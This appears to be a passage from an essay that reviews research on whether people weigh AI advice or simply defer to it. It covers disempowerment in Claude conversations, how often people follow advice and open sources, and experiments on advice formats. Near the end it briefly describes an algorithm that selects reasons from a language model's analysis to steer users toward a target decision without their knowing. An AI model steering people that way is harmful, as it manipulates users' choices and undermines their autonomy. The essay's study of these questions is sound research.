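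In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI system to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations by their potential for *disempowerment*, in which users come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their own values. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand for each type, and were more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. Milder cases were much more frequent.

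The study also looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, which is about as close as chat logs can come to showing deference. But this identifies only people who make their attitude obvious, and most people who defer probably do it quietly, one question at a time, as Colin did. The main measure concerns how a conversation could affect someone, because researchers who see only the chat usually can't tell what the user went on to believe or do.

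In a few conversations, users came back after sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them, and said that they regretted it or that the words had not been their own. These are unusually clear cases of people acting on advice without adopting its reasons. They don't show how common the problem is, because someone who is content with the message, or who regrets it privately, has no reason to return and say so. Users also tended to rate conversations with a potential for disempowerment more favourably than others, so a high rating is poor evidence that someone weighed the advice well.

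Records of work with AI agents raise a similar problem. In its economic research on Claude Code, Anthropic finds a clear division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. But the agent may still be making important decisions. In the farming study, decisions about how to do the analysis went a long way towards settling what the analysts recommended. A log showing that the analyst set the goal and the agent chose the weighting would fit this division, even if the weighting largely determined the recommendation.

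An agent may also ask for permission before it acts, which leaves a record of each approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to these requests when a task needs dozens of them. It also reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude roughly doubles the rate at which it checks in with them. Users may trust Claude with hard tasks, lack the knowledge to see when to step in, or rely on it to ask when it needs them, and a record of their approvals doesn't show which.

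A company that runs a chatbot could learn more by combining its logs with an experiment, for example by randomly omitting the reasons from some low-stakes recommendations and comparing what users did next. It would still need to find out what happened after the conversation ended.

### Whether people act on advice and check its sources

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025). Some talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. When the researchers contacted them again two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it.

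That is a high rate, and it concerns people's own lives rather than invented dilemmas. But it depends on people's reports of what they did, and some advice is harder to follow than other advice. Someone told to walk more may already have been planning to. A person who followed the advice might have trusted the chatbot, recognised a good argument, or been glad of encouragement to do what she already wanted. To separate these explanations, a study would need one group that received the same recommendations without reasons, and another that described its plans beforehand and received no advice.

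People followed the advice more often when the chatbot had detailed information about them. This doesn't show whether they deferred to the chatbot or were persuaded by its reasons, because the information could have made the reasons fit their situation better and could also have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy. The advice brought no lasting benefit to well-being compared with a casual conversation, so a high rate of following it doesn't show that people had picked out the good advice.

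Clicks on sources seem to be a more direct sign of checking. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. Google's AI summaries link to their sources, but people clicked on one of those links in only 1% of their visits to a results page with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

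So people hardly ever opened a summary's sources from the summary itself. Checking may not have been worth the effort for those who knew enough to judge the answer, or who wanted only a rough idea of something unimportant. Google also shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others, so the difference between 8% and 15% may partly reflect what people were looking for.

Even the rare clicks are hard to interpret. A reader who opens a source may want to check the summary, or may accept it and want to know more. A reader can also take the presence of links as a sign that the answer is sound, and so rely on the sources without opening any. Pew's records would show only that this reader didn't click.

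## Ways of giving advice that make people weigh the reasons

When a chatbot begins with "replace it", a user like Colin doesn't need to read the rest. Perhaps people can weigh reasons well and skip them only because they already have an answer. If so, presenting the same content in a different form should change how people use the advice.

### Reasons without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each answer depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions about different meals, and participants received help or feedback only on the second. For some facts, a simulated AI system helped them before they gave their final answer. For others, they learned after answering whether they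 were right, either with or without an explanation.

The third question is the most informative because it is a new case without advice, like Colin's and Marta's dishwashers. Only someone who learned the fact is likely to do better on the next meal with avocado. Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved, so going from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5.

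| Help from the Meal Assistant | Learning with this help | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after the person's own answer | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation alone | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people. Participants reliably learned more than they did from simple feedback only when they got the explanation alone, and a replication found the same result.

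The formats were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is less reliable than the comparisons within each row. By a rough calculation from the reported test statistics, the advantage of leaving out the recommendation is 0.19, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.34. The first experiment used mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers, but that can't explain the difference, because the replication used only volunteers.

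People who saw only the explanation could still work out which meal the Meal Assistant favoured, but they had to read the reason, which people given a recommendation could skip. Those who saw only the explanation also took the fact about avocados on trust, and the Meal Assistant was always right, so the experiment can't show whether this format helps people catch mistakes.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment directly with a language model. *Verification Learning Theory* (October 2026) still cites the 2022 result as its evidence that a recommendation can keep people from learning. The closest later experiment suggests that the recommendation isn't always what prevents learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for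 fictional characters and used GPT-4 to write the explanations.

Some participants read an ordinary explanation, which gave the reasons for the AI's choice. Others read a *contrastive* explanation, which compared that choice with the one a layperson would probably make. For example, if the AI recommends running to someone who wants to lose weight, and most people would choose pilates, the explanation is that running is better cardio, which helps with weight loss. Participants later answered five questions without AI. After adjusting for earlier scores, those who had practised alone got 32% right, those who had read ordinary explanations got 39%, which wasn't reliably better, and those who had read contrastive ones got 47%.

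Everyone who had help in this experiment saw a recommendation, so people can learn from reasons that come with one. It seems to help if the reasons address the mistake the reader was about to make. But the effect was modest, since the eight-point advantage over ordinary explanations is less than half a question out of five.

Withholding answers doesn't guarantee learning either. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* describes an experiment in which students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students working alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints without the answer raised practice scores by 127%, but students who used it did no better or worse on the test than those who had practised alone.

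Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern among adults who solved fraction problems with GPT-5 and then without it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% of people who never had the AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may simply have cared more about understanding fractions.

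### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which helps to narrow down the options and then gives evidence for and against whichever ones the user wants to consider, without having to recommend any. He objects to systems that pick an answer and then justify it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion that could plausibly be melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis. A doctor who suspects melanoma could check the evidence against it, which a justification of that diagnosis might leave out.

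Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who had to judge whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. The system measured how strongly each feature of the house, such as its age, supported each price:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if this price is right ÷ probability of the feature if it is wrong)

Suppose 30% of low-priced houses are more than 80 years old, compared with 10% of other houses. Learning that a house is that old then multiplies the odds of a low price by three. The system uses the logarithm of this factor as the feature's weight, so it can add the weights of all the features instead of multiplying the factors. A positive weight supports a low price, and a negative one counts against it.

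One group saw the AI's recommended price and the evidence about that price. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without a recommendation. The differences in the table come from unrounded figures.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Same evidence, no recommendation | Evidence about every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
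| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gap | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |

Seeing evidence about every price made people much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, without slowing them down. This is some of the best support for the idea that people can weigh reasons when the format makes it possible. Leaving out the recommendation wasn't enough by itself, because people who saw evidence about one unnamed price often couldn't tell what it supported and so ignored it. The fact about avocados worked without a recommendation because people could easily see which meal it favoured.

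The format did not protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the true price was high. In this system, the AI in effect predicts the price with the most evidence in its favour. A reader who adds up the weights no longer defers to the recommendation, but she still relies on the AI for the weights and will usually reach the same verdict.

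In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) got a much less encouraging result. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 characteristics of each of four real people and asked how likely each was to earn more than the median. Participants could earn up to £6 for accuracy. Their score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

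| Help from the AI | Average score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation alone | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always shown | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz found no significant difference in accuracy across the five groups. But the averages and spreads he reports give an interval of about 0.02 to 0.09 for the difference between evidence on request and a bare recommendation, so evidence on request, the format Miller proposed, may have made accuracy worse. This comparison is the most extreme of ten possible ones, so it is weaker evidence than the interval suggests. The groups with evidence were clearly slower than those without it.

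Two differences between the experiments could explain their results. Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen, while people in Kornowicz's last group had to click to see it, and only 63% did so every time. Le and colleagues also chose houses so that the AI was wrong half the time, so following its recommendations led to unusually many errors. Kornowicz's AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in his sample.

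### Answering first or waiting

Another approach keeps the recommendation but delays it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to reduce the carbohydrates. An AI system suggested an answer with an explanation, but named the wrong ingredient to remove on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

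When the AI was wrong, people who faced one of these obstacles chose its wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. However, people without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably. On a stricter measure, which also counted the replacement ingredient, the drop in overreliance could have been due to chance.

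Across all the questions, the obstacles made almost no difference to accuracy. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since people who faced the obstacles did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply that accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. They became better at telling good advice from bad, but benefited less from good advice.

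That improvement may have come from people becoming more attached to their own answer after giving it first, rather than from weighing the AI's reasons. Gajos and Mamykina suggest this may have happened in their own answer-first experiment, in which people learned nothing extra from the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues later found that people did learn when they gave their own answer and then saw a contrastive explanation. Those participants got 43% of subsequent questions right, compared with 32% for people who had practised alone. Again, it may have helped that the explanation addressed the answer they had just given.

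Delay also has drawbacks. A 30-second wait adds six minutes to a dozen questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research as finding that users rate formats that encourage deliberation less favourably. *To Trust or to Think* found weaker evidence of this. People rated the system as more complex when they faced an obstacle (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they weren't reliably less trusting or less willing to use it. People who did better on the questions the AI got wrong tended to like and trust it less, which is more awkward for designers.

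*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to writing with a language model. The 214 participants saw the AI's plan for a piece of writing, and some groups had to answer questions about it before reviewing the draft. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Questions about what would change if the AI altered a step worked less well, although users thought they were more helpful. Combining the two kinds brought no further benefit and may have been worse.

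A question about assumptions might have helped the analysts in the farming study notice that their agent's plan counted every farm equally.

### What users say they want

Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people how much guidance they wanted on health and money. According to *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, a blog post about the study, people preferred an AI to give them the options and leave the choice to them, but wanted a human expert to add a recommendation. The researchers suggest that people expect AI systems and experts to play different roles.

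Advice without a recommendation seems to fit this preference, but a list of options doesn't by itself give the user reasons. If an adviser lists three savings accounts without comment, the user has to do all the comparing.

People's behaviour also looks rather different. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants could ask GPT-5 for anything, and 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. Wiesenfeld and Nov themselves point out that many people keep using AI agents that make decisions for them. This may not be a contradiction, since someone can want to control her savings and not care who solves a fraction problem in a paid online study. It would be better to ask people which format they want for a real decision about their own money and then record which one they use.

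The preference may not be stable either. Wiesenfeld and Nov cite research in which people were much more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's, but the difference nearly disappeared when the AI had human-like features. People might want recommendations from a friendlier chatbot too.

### When withholding the recommendation does harm

If an adviser is usually right, people who don't get its recommendation will make mistakes they could have avoided. Le and colleagues' figures give a sense of when this outweighs the benefit. Compared with a recommendation, evidence about every price made people 6.6 percentage points less likely to agree with the AI when it was right and 20.6 points less likely when it was wrong. Suppose everyone who avoided a wrong answer went on to choose the right one. The two formats would then produce the same number of correct decisions when

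share of AI answers that are right × 6.6 = share that are wrong × 20.6

Withholding the recommendation breaks even, in correct decisions, when the AI is right about 76% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, withholding it would lead to about five fewer correct decisions in every hundred. The real break-even point is probably lower, because some people who avoid one wrong price will choose another wrong one. But people might respond differently to an AI they know is highly accurate.

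People don't always do worse when they see reasons without a recommendation. Those who saw only the Meal Assistant's explanations made 0.42 of the possible improvement while they had its help, compared with 0.34 for people in the earlier experiment who also saw its recommendation. Giving people a fact can be as good as giving them the answer if that fact settles the question, but when the answer depends on many factors, people may find it hard to weigh them without a recommendation.

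INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a chess experiment that compared recommended moves with signals that drew players' attention without suggesting a move. The attention signals improved the immediate decision less than the recommendations did, but they also led to stronger play in the moves that followed. One player said of the recommended moves, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The attention signals gave no reasons, so their benefit must have come from making players think for themselves.

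Some people can put less effort into thinking than others. When Gajos and Mamykina combined their third experiment with its replication, people who enjoy demanding mental work scored 0.39 for learning from explanations alone, while the rest scored 0.26. A person who is ill or exhausted might learn even less from a page of evidence and might need the recommendation more. But saving people effort can also leave them less able to solve problems on their own. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people randomly assigned to work with GPT-5 later solved 71% of problems without it, while people who never had it solved 77%.

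One approach is to vary the format of the advice. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release, describes a system that chooses between a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer. It takes account of the person's skill, how much they enjoy thinking and how confident the AI is. Its effect depends largely on its training goal. If it were trained only for immediate accuracy, it might keep giving full recommendations to people who dislike effort, who would then keep deferring to it.

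An AI adviser can also influence people by choosing which reasons to show. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an algorithm that selects pieces of a language model's analysis to nudge the user towards a target decision. The user may reach that decision without ever seeing a recommendation. Miller's format reduces this risk by including evidence on both sides and letting users decide which options to explore. But the system still filters out options it rates as unlikely, so a doctor can't weigh the evidence for a diagnosis that the system has removed and she hasn't thought of herself.

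*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes avoiding that influence by having a person and an AI system judge each case separately, after which a person approves the final choice. It argues that people don't distinguish right from wrong advice well enough and also rely on advice too little overall, so a format that only makes them more sceptical would solve one problem and worsen the other. Judging separately prevents the AI's selection of reasons from shaping the person's initial view, but it also prevents good reasons from improving that view.
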